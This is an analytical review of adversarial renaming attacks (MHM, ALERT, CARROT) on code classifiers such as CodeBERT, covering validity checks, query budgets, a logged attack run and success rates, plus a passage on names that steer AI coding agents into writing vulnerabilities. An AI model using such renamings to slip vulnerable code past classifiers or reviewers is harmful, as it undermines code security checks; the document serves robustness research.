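The participants rated a single statement about both whether a name looked natural and whether its meaning fit, so a low rating doesn't show which was the problem. The sample also left out longer functions and those on which any of the three attacks failed. ALERT may have to rename more variables in those functions, which could make the result look less natural.

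How believable the candidate names must be depends on the purpose of the attack. Someone who wants to get vulnerable code past a classifier and a human reviewer needs believable names. The ALERT study cites earlier research in which reviewers of Eclipse and Mozilla rejected 21.7% of patches for bad names or breaches of coding conventions. A tester who only wants to know whether a classifier depends on names can use odd ones.

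Edit distance, a common measure of how much a text has changed, is a poor substitute for human ratings here because it doesn't capture whether a new name fits. Sun and colleagues generated 300 successful adversarial examples and found an average edit distance of 0.0458 for renaming, compared with 0.3807 for inserting code that has no effect. These figures support their claim that renaming changes less of the program.

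### Renamings that break the program

A renaming attack is valid only if the program still behaves as before. Four kinds of error can violate this condition, and some of them produce code that still compiles.

The first is capture, in which a new name accidentally takes over a reference to something else:

```c
int total = 10;
int add(int n) {
    return total + n;
}
```

Here `add(5)` returns 15. If an attack renames `n` to `total`, the last line becomes `return total + total;`, where both names refer to the parameter, and the result is 10. The compiler accepts this, although GCC can warn about it with the option `-Wshadow`. A test that compares outputs would catch it. MHM's filter prevents the error when it is applied to the whole program, but not when it is applied only to the function `add`, which doesn't define `total`. ALERT's stricter filter prevents it in both cases.

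Renaming can go wrong when a program already contains shadowing, where a variable in an inner block hides an outer one with the same name. Renaming both variables together is safe, but a tool that tries to rename only one may miss an occurrence. Suppose a loop begins `for (int i = 0; i < 3; i++)` and another `i` exists outside it. If the tool changes the first two occurrences in the loop to `k` but misses `i++`, the code still compiles, but the loop increments the outer `i` and does not stop after three iterations. The test therefore needs a time limit.

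C replaces macros with their definitions before it compiles a program. Zhang and colleagues removed macros before the attack and restored them afterwards. If a program contains `#define N 100`, removing that line makes `N` look like an unused name. An attack could then rename a variable to `N`, and restoring the macro would turn `int N` into `int 100`, which the compiler rejects. A macro can also print the name of a variable. In that case, even a consistent renaming from `a` to `argc` changes the output from `a = 5` to `argc = 5`, which can be detected only by running the program.

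Fields cause errors when an attack replaces text without checking what each name refers to. In `int offset = buffer->offset;`, the first `offset` is a variable and the second is a field. Changing both to `pos` causes a compilation error if the structure has no field called `pos`. If it does have one, the program compiles and reads the wrong value. In Python, a missing field causes an error only when the affected line runs. Renaming a Python function's parameter can also break calls in other files that pass the argument by name.

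Checking that the renamed program still parses is not enough. DrLC's tests add a prefix to every identifier twice and then parse the result, but a faulty renaming that produces `total + total` would still parse. The Java test also relies on the parser, tree-sitter, raising an exception if the code is malformed, but tree-sitter is designed to recover from syntax errors and return a tree. The test should check that tree for error markers.

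Besides parsing their results, Zhang and colleagues restored the macros and constants, compiled the adversarial examples and ran them on test cases. Every output matched that of the original program, but such tests cover only the inputs tried. For local variables in C, a tester can also compile both versions with the same settings and no debugging information, then compare the machine code. Compilation normally removes local names, so a correct renaming should produce identical machine code, which would show that the two versions behave alike on every input. The code must compile for this, so `buffer_empty` would first have to go back into its project, where the type `Buffer` is defined.

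## Setting the query budget, with a logged run

The cap m on iterations and the number c of candidate names per iteration control how many queries MHM can make on a program. Zhang and colleagues list both among the inputs to Algorithm 1 but give no value for either, so anyone who runs MHM has to choose them. Later users have set ceilings ranging from about 200 to about 3,000 queries per program.

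In Algorithm 1 as written, only the iteration cap m determines the number of queries. MHM queries the victim model once on the original program and once per iteration. The iteration counter starts at 1 and the loop runs while it is below m, so a cap of 100 allows 99 iterations and 100 queries in total. The loop doesn't stop on success, so MHM would use all 100 queries even if its first renaming fooled the classifier. Someone who needs only one misclassified program can stop at the first, and the cap then matters only for programs on which the attack fails.

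Zhang and colleagues give only rough run times, several hours for their experiments with MHM and several days for those with the genetic algorithm. The genetic algorithm kept a population of 32 programs for up to 30 rounds and also ran a language model to filter them. The paper doesn't give query counts, so it's unclear how much of the time MHM saved came from making fewer queries and how much from not running the language model.

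### Querying names in batches

The ALERT study used a version of MHM that makes more queries per iteration. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* states that MHM has to query the victim model many times in each iteration, not just once. It also attributes a setting of 30 names per iteration to Zhang and colleagues, but their AAAI paper recommends no number, and the only 30 among its settings is the cap on the genetic algorithm's iterations. The value may instead come from the code released with MHM or from MHA, the earlier attack on text, which picks 30 possible replacements for a word.

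ALERT capped its runs of MHM-NS, which is MHM with ALERT's candidate names, at 100 iterations. At 30 queries per iteration, that allows at most about 3,000 queries per program.

The *main_attack.py* script for another attack, CodeBERT-Attack (DrLC, 2020), has much lower defaults of 20 iterations with 10 candidate names each. It passes both numbers to MHM when MHM runs as the baseline.

| Version | Iteration cap | Names queried per iteration | Approximate ceiling |
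|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithm 1 with a cap of 100 | 100 | 1 | 100 |
| CodeBERT-Attack script, default settings | 20 | up to 10 | 200 |
| MHM-NS in the ALERT study | 100 | up to 30 | 3,000 |

The middle row assumes that the script's version of MHM queries all 10 names. The same defaults allow more queries for CodeBERT-Attack, which tries 10 names for each of up to five identifiers in every iteration. It can therefore make at most about 1,000 queries, plus those it needs to choose the identifiers. It rarely uses them all, because it stops after the first iteration that fails to lower the classifier's confidence.

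Batches also change how the search behaves. Suppose MHM queries 30 names for one variable, then applies its acceptance rule to the name that lowers the confidence most. The table shows how this affects the average number of queries needed in the earlier example, where the classifier makes a mistake only when two variables both have their trigger names.

| Search | One trigger lowers confidence | One trigger raises confidence |
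|---|---|---|
| One name at a time, MHM's rule | 1,300 | 20,400 |
| Best of 30 names, MHM's rule | 330 | never succeeds |
| Best of 30 names, accept unless confidence rises | 300 | never succeeds |

When one trigger lowers the confidence, batches make MHM about four times as efficient. MHM risks accepting a bad proposal and losing the first trigger only once every 30 queries with batches, instead of on every query with single names.

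When one trigger raises the confidence, it is never the best name in its batch, so the search never applies the acceptance rule to it. MHM with batches can move to a worse program only if every name in the batch is worse than the current one. Choosing the best name before applying the acceptance rule removes much of the randomness that should help MHM escape dead ends.

### Why 100 iterations

ALERT bases its cap on a trial run using 5% of the test data for vulnerability prediction. More than 95% of the successful adversarial examples in that run appeared before iteration 100.

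The trial was small, since 5% of the 2,732 test functions is about 137. CodeBERT classified 63.76% of the test functions correctly, and MHM-NS later succeeded on 35.66% of the eligible ones. If the sample was typical and CodeBERT was the victim, the trial had about 30 successes, at most one of them after iteration 100. The paper doesn't give the trial's iteration limit, and a program that needed more iterations would have counted as a failure instead of a late success.

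The study then used the same cap for its other two tasks, clone detection and authorship attribution. A cap that suits short C functions may be too low for programs with many variables, because MHM picks a variable at random in each iteration. Over 100 iterations, a given variable has a 0.6% chance of never being picked in a program with 20 variables, and a 13% chance in a program with 50. With DrLC's default of 20 iterations, that chance is 36% in a program with 20 variables.

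ALERT's own genetic algorithm runs for at most five times as many rounds as there are variables in the program, or 10 rounds, whichever is greater.

### A run on one function

ALERT's code comes with logs of ALERT and MHM-NS attacking CodeBERT on the same C function from the vulnerability data. The function appears to handle Ogg audio. CodeBERT's initial confidence in the correct label is 0.599. There are only two labels, so an attack succeeds once that confidence drops below 0.5.

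ALERT needed two renamings. Changing `p` to `php` lowered the confidence to 0.502, and changing `extradata` to `extadata` lowered it to 0.479. The attack took 148 queries and about 8 seconds.

MHM-NS took 713 queries and 42 seconds. It ran for 26 iterations, accepting 21 proposals and rejecting four before it succeeded on the last. It averaged about 27 queries per iteration rather than the nominal 30, perhaps because some candidate names were already in use or otherwise unusable. Both attacks made about 17 queries per second, so nearly all of the difference in time comes from the number of queries.

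The table shows nine of the 26 iterations. The fourth column is the acceptance ratio printed in the log, and the fifth is the ratio calculated from the two confidences, (1 − after)/(1 − before), before rounding.

| Iteration | Renaming | Confidence | Printed ratio | Recomputed ratio | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | `extradata_size` to `extradada_address` | 0.599 to 0.594 | 1.088 | 1.012 | accepted |
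| 6 | `p` to `tp` | 0.564 to 0.558 | 1.114 | 1.015 | accepted |
| 13 | `up` to `point` | 0.562 to 0.597 | 1.123 | 0.919 | accepted |
| 15 | `extradada_capacity` to `extradATA_capacity` | 0.597 to 0.581 | 1.039 | 1.039 | accepted |
| 20 | `extradATA_capacity` to `extradada_capacity` | 0.565 to 0.579 | 0.994 | 0.967 | rejected |
| 22 | `oggcloud` to `ottchannel` | 0.557 to 0.585 | 0.991 | 0.937 | rejected |
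| 24 | `oggcloud` to `ogform` | 0.564 to 0.588 | 0.983 | 0.945 | rejected |
| 25 | `oggcloud` to `gowstage` | 0.564 to 0.584 | 0.982 | 0.953 | rejected |
| 26 | `point` to `a` | 0.564 to 0.492 | 1.000 | 1.166 | success |

The search made little steady progress. The confidence fell to 0.544 by iteration 8, rose to 0.597 by iteration 13 and was 0.564 before the last step. The first 25 iterations lowered it by 0.035 in total, and the final renaming lowered it by another 0.072.

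That final renaming changed the variable originally named `p`, the same one that ALERT changed first. MHM-NS had already renamed it to `tp`, `up` and `point`. It picked this variable only four times but picked `oggstream` eight times, and `oggstream` accounted for three of the four rejections. Choosing variables at random wastes many queries when one variable matters much more than the others, because each choice uses about 27 queries.

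ALERT spends some queries at the start to find out which variables matter. For each occurrence i of a variable, it replaces the name with a placeholder for an unknown token and measures how far the confidence falls. It adds up these drops to score the variable v:

score(v) = Σ (C(x)[y] − C(xᵢ)[y]),

where xᵢ is the program with occurrence i hidden. The ranking costs one query per occurrence. ALERT then goes through the variables from the highest score to the lowest and tries all the candidate names for each. Unless one of them succeeds, it keeps the version with the lowest confidence and moves on to the next variable.

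MHM-NS had renamed five variables by the end of its run, but fooling the classifier may not require all five changes. A tester could check by restoring the original names one at a time, using one query for each.

### How the code seems to differ from Algorithm 1

Judging from the log, the MHM-NS code seems to depart from the published algorithm in several ways. ALERT builds on the code that Zhang and colleagues released, so that code may have the same differences. These are inferences from the output of a single run, and only the sampler's source code can confirm them.

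Under the published rule, MHM keeps a proposal with a ratio of 0.994 in 99.4% of cases. The log has four ratios below 1, all between 0.982 and 0.994, and all four led to rejections. The chance of that is

0.006 × 0.009 × 0.017 × 0.018 ≈ 1.7 × 10⁻⁸,

or about 2 in 100 million. The code therefore seems to use a fixed threshold, at or just below 1, in place of a random draw. Every proposal with a printed ratio of 1.000 or more was accepted, as both rules require.

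Most of the printed ratios also don't match the printed confidences. In iteration 13 the confidence rose from 0.562 to 0.597, which should give a ratio of 0.919, but the log has 1.123. The code probably used the printed ratios, because its decisions fit them. With the recomputed ratios, the chance of four rejections under the published rule would still be only about 5 in a million, and a fixed threshold wouldn't explain why the code accepted a ratio of 0.919 and rejected one of 0.967.

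Over the first 25 iterations, the printed ratio matches the recomputed one five times, allowing for rounding, and is higher the other 20 times. We would expect this if the code calculated the ratio for the best name in each batch but then often renamed the variable to another name from the same batch. The confidence after each accepted renaming is also the starting confidence in the next iteration, so the search seems to have continued from the worse program.

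If so, this mistake made the run longer. A ratio of 1.123 in iteration 13 implies that some name in the batch would have lowered the confidence to about 0.508, just short of success, but the run moved to a program with a confidence of 0.597. Of the 21 accepted proposals, nine raised the confidence, nine lowered it and three left it unchanged. If the published experiments used the same code, MHM-NS probably needed more queries than a corrected version would have.

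In all three unchanged cases, the attack tried to rename the variable that was originally `vendor`, and the confidence stayed the same to five decimal places, which is odd. Perhaps the model didn't receive the part of the program that contained the variable, or the code failed to make the replacement.

The last line of the log has a ratio of exactly 1.000, although the confidences give 1.166. The code probably checks first whether any name in the batch changes the label, and if one does, stops and prints 1 without calculating the ratio. Algorithm 1 sometimes discards a successful name, and checking first avoids this.

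Lines 5 and 10 of Algorithm 1 refer to the original program where the derivation requires the current one. In the logged run, the original program's weight was 0.401, and the four rejected programs had weights 1.03 to 1.05 times as high. The code would have accepted all four if it had followed line 10 as printed. It also kept track of the current names, since it went on to rename `tp` and `up`. Both lines therefore look like slips in the pseudocode that the code doesn't share, at least in MHM-NS.

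Put together, the most likely procedure for one iteration is:

1. Pick a variable at random and query the victim model on up to 30 new names for it.
2. If any of them changes the label, stop and return that program.
3. Otherwise, calculate α* for the name that lowers the confidence most.
4. If α* is below about 1, keep the current program. If not, rename the variable, though apparently not always to the name that gave the ratio.

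This is closer to hill climbing with randomly chosen variables than to Metropolis-Hastings sampling, because the acceptance step is deterministic once the threshold is fixed. The run did move to worse programs, but apparently by mistake.

### Average costs

ALERT made 79% fewer queries than MHM-NS on this function, an unusually large reduction compared with 49.62% across the whole study. ALERT's greedy stage alone made 82.57% fewer.

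For every 1,000 queries MHM-NS made, ALERT made about 504, including about 174 in the greedy stage. The remaining 330 came from the genetic algorithm, even though ALERT runs it only on programs that the greedy stage failed to break. *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code* shows the query counts only on a normalized scale, so they can't be compared with absolute numbers from other studies.

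In the worst case, ALERT can use more queries than MHM-NS, which is allowed 3,000. ALERT's genetic algorithm can produce 64 new versions of the program in each round. A function with 10 variables allows 50 rounds, or up to 3,200 queries on top of the greedy stage. With 20 variables, the genetic stage can reach 6,400. ALERT's lower average query count depends on finding most of its successes early.

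The running totals in the two logs show that after seven functions, ALERT had made 5,878 queries and succeeded five times, while MHM-NS had made 10,114 and succeeded four times. At 27 queries per iteration, a failed MHM-NS run uses about 2,700 queries, so its three failures probably account for around 80% of its total. Including failed runs, MHM-NS used about 2,500 queries per success and ALERT about 1,200. The successful run described above used only 713.

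Including failures therefore changes the average a lot. DrLC's script leaves them out, dividing the total time spent on successful attacks by the number of successes. An attack can look fast by this measure even if it spends most of its time on programs it never breaks. Lowering the cap also improves the figure, because the slowest successes become failures and drop out of the average.

For a tester with a limited number of queries, the cap mainly limits how many go to programs that won't break. Reducing it from 100 iterations to 50 would save MHM-NS about 1,400 queries on every failure and lose only the successes that come after iteration 50. The trial in the ALERT paper doesn't show how many that would be, because it reports the share of successes before iteration 100 but not before any earlier point. A tester can find out by running a small sample with a high cap and recording the iteration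 at which each success occurs.

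## Measured success against functionality classifiers

Zhang and colleagues tested MHM on two functionality classifiers, an LSTM and ASTNN. MHM made the LSTM misclassify 71.3% of the attacked programs and made ASTNN, the more accurate classifier, misclassify 92.1%. An attack designed for natural language succeeded only 10.3% of the time against the LSTM.

### The Open Judge experiment

The programs came from the online judging site Open Judge. The dataset has 500 solutions to each of 104 problems, so a random guess would be right about 1% of the time. Zhang and colleagues discarded programs that a C++ parser could not parse, deleted all comments and macros, and replaced every string, integer and decimal number with a placeholder. Of the 52,000 programs, 38,924 remained for training and 9,718 for testing.

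The LSTM, which had two bidirectional layers, classified 92.9% of the test programs correctly, compared with 88.0% for a smaller LSTM in earlier work. ASTNN reached 98.2%, the same as its published accuracy. Its cross-entropy, the average of −log C(x)[y], was 0.06, against 0.23 for the LSTM. These values correspond to typical confidences in the correct label of about 0.94 for ASTNN and 0.79 for the LSTM.

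For each model, the researchers randomly sampled 1,000 test programs that the model classified correctly. They attacked the LSTM with MHM and with a genetic algorithm by Alzantot and colleagues. They ran the genetic algorithm with and without a language model to filter its output.

| Attack | Victim model | Programs that misled the model | Valid share of those | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
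| MHM | ASTNN | 92.1% | 100% | 92.1% |
| MHM | LSTM | 71.3% | 100% | 71.3% |
| Genetic algorithm | LSTM | 92.5% | 11.1% | 10.3% |
| Genetic algorithm, no language model | LSTM | 92.0% | 9.7% | 8.9% |

The success rate is the product of the two columns before it. With 1,000 programs per model, the sampling error is about three percentage points for MHM on the LSTM and two on ASTNN. The unreported iteration cap is a bigger problem, because MHM might have succeeded with more iterations on some of the 28.7% of LSTM programs where it failed.

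### Why validity decides the comparison

The genetic algorithm could change any token, so it misled the LSTM more often than MHM did. It replaces one word at a time with another that has a similar vector. In the short program that adds up integers, it could change `sum` to `total` only in the line `sum += i`. The program would then use an undeclared variable and fail to compile. It could also change `<=` to `<`, which compiles but makes the program print 10 instead of 15 for an input of 5.

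Neither result is equivalent to the original program, so a changed label doesn't count as a mistake. The 92.5% is not comparable with MHM's 71.3% for this reason, and the comparison has to use the last column of the table.

The language model, trained on Open Judge programs, raised the valid share by only 1.4 percentage points. A language model estimates how likely a sequence of tokens is, and it can rate a program as likely even if one variable is undeclared. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the invalid outputs to failed compilation. They describe running MHM's outputs on test cases but not the genetic algorithm's, so some of the genetic algorithm's 10.3% may be programs that compile but compute something different from the original.

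The genetic algorithm was unusable against ASTNN because ASTNN has to parse a program before classifying it, and most of the algorithm's outputs would not parse.

The 61-point gap on the LSTM is therefore good evidence that renaming works as an attack on code, but it does little to show that Metropolis-Hastings is a good way to choose the names. A genetic algorithm that renamed every occurrence of an identifier together, like the one ALERT later included, would also produce only valid programs. Comparing MHM with such an algorithm would have tested the search itself.

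### The more accurate model was easier to fool

ASTNN made about a quarter as many mistakes as the LSTM on unaltered programs and had higher initial confidence, but it did worse under attack. If the samples were typical of the test set, the LSTM would still classify 26.7% of all test programs correctly after an MHM attack, and ASTNN only 7.8%.

The two samples contained different programs, which could have made ASTNN's sample harder to classify. ASTNN classified some programs correctly that the LSTM got wrong, but these make up at most about 7% of its sample. Even if MHM fooled ASTNN on all of them, its success rate on the rest would be above 91%.

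Vocabulary size may explain part of the difference. ASTNN had the larger vocabulary, so MHM probably had more names to try against it. Giving both models the same vocabulary could check this, but the paper doesn't include that test.

### Names as a shortcut

Zhang and colleagues explain their results with a distinction between robust and non-robust features, which they take from work on images by Ilyas and colleagues. A feature f assigns a number to each program. With two categories, labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if

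E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ

for some positive ρ, where E is the average over the data. This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is robust if it remains useful after the worst permitted change to each program:

E[min y · f(x′)] ≥ γ

for some positive γ, where the minimum is over all permitted versions x′ of x.

The variable name `sushu`, Pinyin for "prime number", shows how a feature can be useful without being robust. Suppose that half the programs in a dataset test for prime numbers (y = +1) and half do something else (y = −1). Let f be +1 if a program has a variable named `sushu` and −1 if it doesn't. If half of the prime-number programs use this name and none of the others do, the average of y · f is 0.5, so the feature is useful. But an attacker can remove the name from every prime-number program and add it to every other program. The average then falls to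 −1, which means f is wrong for every program. Renaming can't change features such as whether a program calculates a remainder with `%`.

MHM's change from `sushu` to `maxindex` left the program's logic as it was, so the classifier must have used the name.

MHM's success rate is strong evidence that names can override the code's logic, but it doesn't show how much the classifier depends on names in ordinary use. MHM tries many names and reports the ones that cause a mistake, so it could have a high success rate even against a classifier that mostly uses the logic, if a few unusual names were enough to mislead it. A tester could measure ordinary dependence by giving every identifier a neutral name and seeing how far accuracy falls.

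*NameTrap* (2026) tested whether variable names could steer six AI coding agents toward introducing security vulnerabilities. Names chosen to suggest a particular type of vulnerability succeeded 31.1% of the time on average, compared with 11.8% for random names and 6.6% for neutral ones. The gap was widest for Aider, with rates of 56.0%, 20.0% and 8.0%, respectively.

Random names sometimes worked well, succeeding 60.0% of the time when the target was a faulty use of cryptography and the agent was Claude Code. This task is too different from functionality classification for the rate to carry over, but the result shows why a test of names needs a neutral condition.

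### The effect of removing strings and numbers

The placeholders may have made the classifiers depend more on names. After preprocessing, the program that adds up integers looks roughly like this:

```c
int main() {
    int a, i, sum = INT;
    scanf(STR, &a);
    for (i = INT; i <= a; i++)
        sum += i;
    printf(STR, sum);
    return INT;
}
```

Strings and numbers can be strong clues to which problem a program solves. A program that prints "leap year" or divides by 400 is easy to recognize. Some problems may differ only in their numbers. If one exercise asks for a count of multiples of 3 and another for multiples of 7, both solutions contain the test `i % INT == INT` after preprocessing. A classifier could then tell them apart only by identifier names or by incidental differences in how people write the code.

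Replacing strings and numbers with placeholders also freed space in the LSTM's vocabulary, which was limited to 5,000 entries. Those entries could go to identifiers instead, so the model could learn more names and MHM could choose from a larger set.

These are reasons to expect an effect, but its size is unknown. ASTNN matched its published accuracy on the preprocessed data, so it didn't need the missing strings and numbers to do well. Names may have taken their place, or the structure of the code may have been enough all along. To find out, one could train the same model with and without placeholders and attack both versions with the same names and number of queries. If the success rate falls when the strings and numbers are restored, the 71.3% and 92.1% partly reflect the preprocessing.

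*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* (2022) suggests training classifiers on programs whose identifiers have all been replaced with generic names such as `var1` and `var2`. Renaming then has no effect, because preprocessing undoes it. The paper warns that accuracy could drop sharply. The size of that drop would show how much the classifier relied on names.

### A broader test with CARROT

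The same 2022 paper, by MHM's first author and colleagues, introduced CARROT, a framework for measuring and improving the robustness of code classifiers. The researchers compared its attacks with MHM on seven models and three tasks. The tasks were functionality classification, again with Open Judge programs; clone detection, or deciding whether two programs do the same thing; and defect prediction, or predicting whether a program is correct, gives wrong answers, runs too long or crashes. They attacked a random fifth of the test programs and repeated this five times.

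CARROT's renaming attack is a white-box attack. To rename a variable s, it gives each possible new name t the score

(e(t) − e(s)) / ‖e(t) − e(s)‖ · ∂L/∂e(s),

where e is the vector that the model stores for a name and L is the model's loss. The score is high when the step from the old vector to the new one goes in the direction in which the loss rises fastest. Since the attack scores only real names, it never has to round a vector to the nearest name.

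CARROT then queries the victim model on the names with the highest scores. If one of them changes the label, the attack stops. Otherwise, CARROT keeps the name that lowers the model's confidence most, or the current name if none lowers it.

*Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* reports the percentage by which an attack lowers a model's performance. For functionality classification, this equals the attack success rate. If an attack fools a model on 75% of the programs that it classified correctly, its accuracy falls by 75%, for example from 95.6% to 23.9%. The two figures aren't equivalent for the other two tasks, which use the F1 score, a combination of the share of a model's positive answers that are right and the share of true cases it finds.

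Across the three tasks, MHM lowered performance by 75.5% on average, and CARROT's renaming attack lowered it by 87.2%. CARROT had the advantage of using gradients, which MHM doesn't, and it needed fewer queries.

Random renaming also did considerable damage. The table shows the average for each of the six functionality classifiers, along with its accuracy before any attack.

| Model | Functionality accuracy before attack | Average performance lost to random renaming | Tasks in the average |
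|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 93.8% | 66.1% | all three |
| LSTM | 95.6% | 60.0% | all three |
| ASTNN | 98.0% | 45.7% | all three |
| LSCNN | 94.9% | 51.9% | all three |
| TBCNN | 90.6% | 65.2% | all three |
| CodeBERT | 96.9% | 61.6% | functionality and defects |

GRU is a simpler variant of the LSTM. LSCNN processes a program one statement at a time, and TBCNN processes the program's syntax tree. The seventh model, CDLH, only detects clones. Random renaming lowered its performance by 64.4%.

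These averages probably overstate the effect on functionality for some models because they include defect prediction, where GRU, LSTM and ASTNN had losses above 70%. The average loss over the other two tasks must therefore have been below 65% for GRU, 55% for LSTM and 34% for ASTNN.

CodeBERT was still vulnerable to renaming despite being pretrained on a large collection of code. Random renaming reduced its performance about as much as the LSTM's, although the averages cover different tasks. CARROT's renaming attack lowered CodeBERT's F1 score by more than 90%.

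The researchers also counted the programs that survived every CARROT attack, including one that inserts statements with no effect. In functionality classification, fewer than 2% survived for GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, including 1.4% for the LSTM. On average across the three models, more than 19 times as many programs survived MHM. If that factor held for the LSTM, about 27% of programs would survive MHM, close to the 28.7% on which it failed in 2020. The LSTMs and the preprocessing were not identical, but the similar figures suggest that a stronger attack could have succeeded on most of the programs on which MHM failed in the first experiment.

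The newer results also cast doubt on whether ASTNN is easier to fool than an LSTM. On functionality classification, almost no programs survived attack with either model. Random renaming hurt ASTNN less on average, partly because of ASTNN's strong resistance on clone detection. MHM needed roughly 1,200 queries per success against ASTNN on functionality, well above its overall average of 457. The gap between 71.3% and 92.1% may therefore depend on the settings of the first experiment.

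Programs looked more unusual after a successful MHM attack. Nine computer science students examined short programs from the functionality data and counted anything that seemed unusual, such as an odd variable name. They found an average of 0.965 unusual parts per program after MHM, 1.019 after random renaming and 0.839 after CARROT. The original programs had about half as many as the CARROT versions, so MHM added roughly 0.5 per program on average. The sample contained only programs on which all three attacks had succeeded, so it may favor cases that needed few changes.

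### How much the acceptance rule adds

Random renaming is the natural baseline for MHM because any advantage of the acceptance rule should appear as a higher success rate. Weighting the averages in *Towards Robustness of Deep Program Processing Models* by the number of tasks gives a mean loss of 58.6% for random renaming and 75.5% for MHM over 18 combinations of model and task. The difference is about 17 points, so random renaming achieved more than three quarters of MHM's effect.

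Even those 17 points can't all be due to the acceptance rule, because the random baseline has one too. It is a greedy search that tries one random name at a time and keeps it only if the classifier's confidence falls. The comparison did not include a version that keeps every proposal.

The attacks also had very different query limits. Against GRU, LSTM and ASTNN, random renaming had 100 iterations with one name each, while MHM had 50 iterations with 40 candidate names each. MHM averaged 457 queries per success, far more than its 50 iterations, so this version of MHM must have queried several names per iteration. If it queried all 40, it could make up to 2,000 queries, 20 times as many as random renaming.

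A 20-fold difference in the number of queries can produce a large gap in success rate even without the acceptance rule. If one in 1,000 possible renamings fools the classifier on a program, an attack that tries renamings at random has a 9.5% chance of finding one in 100 queries and an 86.5% chance in 2,000.

The results for the other models support this explanation. Against LSCNN, TBCNN, CodeBERT and CDLH, the researchers reduced MHM to 20 iterations with 10 candidate names each. With these settings, the random attacks generally left fewer programs correctly classified than MHM did on functionality and defect prediction. The researchers suggest that with only 10 candidates, MHM may become completely random. If so, most of MHM's advantage over random renaming came from the number of names it tried at each step.

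The count of surviving programs for the random attacks combines renaming with the random insertion of useless statements, whereas MHM only renames. Inserting statements without any renaming lowered CodeBERT's performance by 25.1%, so the insertions may explain the random attacks' lead. The result therefore doesn't prove that random renaming alone beats MHM.

In clone detection, MHM did much better against ASTNN and TBCNN than CARROT's renaming attack did. The researchers saw in their logs that CARROT often got stuck when none of its proposed names lowered the classifier's confidence. They concluded that randomness may help attacks on this task a lot.

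MHM's useful randomness could come from how it chooses names rather than from its acceptance rule. When CARROT rejects all its candidates for a variable, the program doesn't change, so the gradient and the ranking of names don't either. The next time CARROT picks that variable, it tries the same names unless another renaming has succeeded in the meantime. MHM draws new names each time, so it can find one that works on a later try even if it never accepts a worse program.

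## Measured success against authorship attribution

Zhang and colleagues did not test MHM on authorship attribution. The widely cited success rates for this task, 19.27% against CodeBERT and 32.11% against GraphCodeBERT, come from the 2022 paper on ALERT, *Natural Attack for Pre-trained Models of Code*. They are for MHM-NS, which searches ALERT's natural-looking names instead of MHM's own list. *An Extensive Study on Adversarial Attack against Pre-trained Models of Code* also lists authorship attribution among ALERT's original tasks, but lists only functionality classification for MHM.

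### The Code Jam test

The programs came from Google Code Jam, a yearly programming contest. Contest code suits authorship research because many people solve the same problems, so a classifier has to tell them apart by style. Alsulami and colleagues had collected ten files from each of 70 authors. Most were in Python, but the ALERT researchers removed some C++ files, which left 660. They trained on 528 and tested on the other 132.

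Removing the C++ files probably removed four authors as well. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (Dipongkor, Yao and Moran, 2025) lists a Code Jam set of 660 Python files by 66 authors, with ten files each. If the files were split evenly across authors, a classifier would train on eight files per author and be tested on two.

CodeBERT identified the correct author for 90.35% of the test files and GraphCodeBERT for 89.48%. A random guess among the 66 authors would be right 1.5% of the time. The researchers attacked both models with MHM-NS, ALERT's greedy stage alone, and the full ALERT, which adds a genetic algorithm.

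| Victim model | Attack | Success rate | Programs out of 109 | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeBERT | MHM-NS | 19.27% | 21 | 13–28% |
| CodeBERT | ALERT, greedy stage | 30.28% | 33 | 22–39% |
| CodeBERT | ALERT | 35.78% | 39 | 27–45% |
| GraphCodeBERT | MHM-NS | 32.11% | 35 | 24–41% |
| GraphCodeBERT | ALERT, greedy stage | 46.79% | 51 | 38–56% |
| GraphCodeBERT | ALERT | 61.47% | 67 | 52–70% |

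The paper gives only the percentages. The last two columns are inferred from a total of 109 programs, which fits all six rates (the first is 21/109 = 19.27%). No other total up to 132 fits all six.

The total should be below 132, because the attacks skip programs that the model already gets wrong or that have no local variables, but it's less clear why it is 109. An accuracy of 90.35% would leave about 119 programs, so about ten of those would have to lack local variables. But no whole number of files out of 132 gives 90.35%, since 119 gives 90.15% and 120 gives 90.91%. Wen, Hu and colleagues fine-tuned CodeBERT on the same data in *Variable Renaming-Based Adversarial Test Generation for Code Model* (2025) and reported an accuracy of 82.58%, which matches 109 out of 132. CodeBERT may therefore have classified 109 files correctly in both studies, in which case the 90.35% comes from some other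 calculation.

With so few programs, each one changes the success rate by almost a percentage point. For p = 21/109, n = 109 and z = 1.96, the Wilson formula gives a 95% interval of

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n) = (0.210 ± 0.076) / 1.035,

or about 13% to 28%. This covers only the luck of which files ended up in the test. A different group of authors could give a rate outside the interval.

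The intervals for MHM-NS and ALERT on CodeBERT just overlap, but both attacks targeted the same programs, so a paired comparison is more sensitive than comparing the intervals. ALERT fooled CodeBERT on 39 programs and MHM-NS on 21. The evidence for ALERT's advantage is weakest if the two attacks never succeeded on the same program. Even then, two equally good attacks would produce a split at least this uneven only about 3% of the time.

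### MHM-NS on the other two tasks

The ALERT study also ran MHM-NS on vulnerability detection and clone detection.

| Task | MHM-NS on CodeBERT | MHM-NS on GraphCodeBERT |
|---|---|---|
| Authorship attribution | 19.27% | 32.11% |
| Vulnerability detection | 35.66% | 55.17% |
| Clone detection | 20.05% | 3.42% |

The vulnerability classifiers were easy to attack because they were less than 64% accurate on a binary task. The clone detectors were about 97% accurate on 4,000 test pairs, so the sampling error in the attack's success rates against them is less than two percentage points, far smaller than for authorship attribution.

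GraphCodeBERT was easier to fool than CodeBERT on authorship attribution and vulnerability detection, but much harder on clone detection. Nguyen, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns*, suggest that renaming works better on GraphCodeBERT because the model receives variable names a second time, in a graph of how data moves through the program. That explanation fits the first two results but not the 3.42% on clone detection.

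### Comparison with the functionality results

MHM's success rates of 71.3% and 92.1% on functionality are two to five times as high as those of MHM-NS on authorship. The two experiments differ too much for this gap to show that authorship classifiers are more resistant to renaming. MHM drew from a far longer list of names than MHM-NS, could rename functions as well as variables, and may have had a different cap on iterations. MHM also attacked an LSTM and ASTNN trained from scratch on hundreds of C and C++ programs per category, while MHM-NS attacked pretrained models that had about eight Python files per author to learn from.

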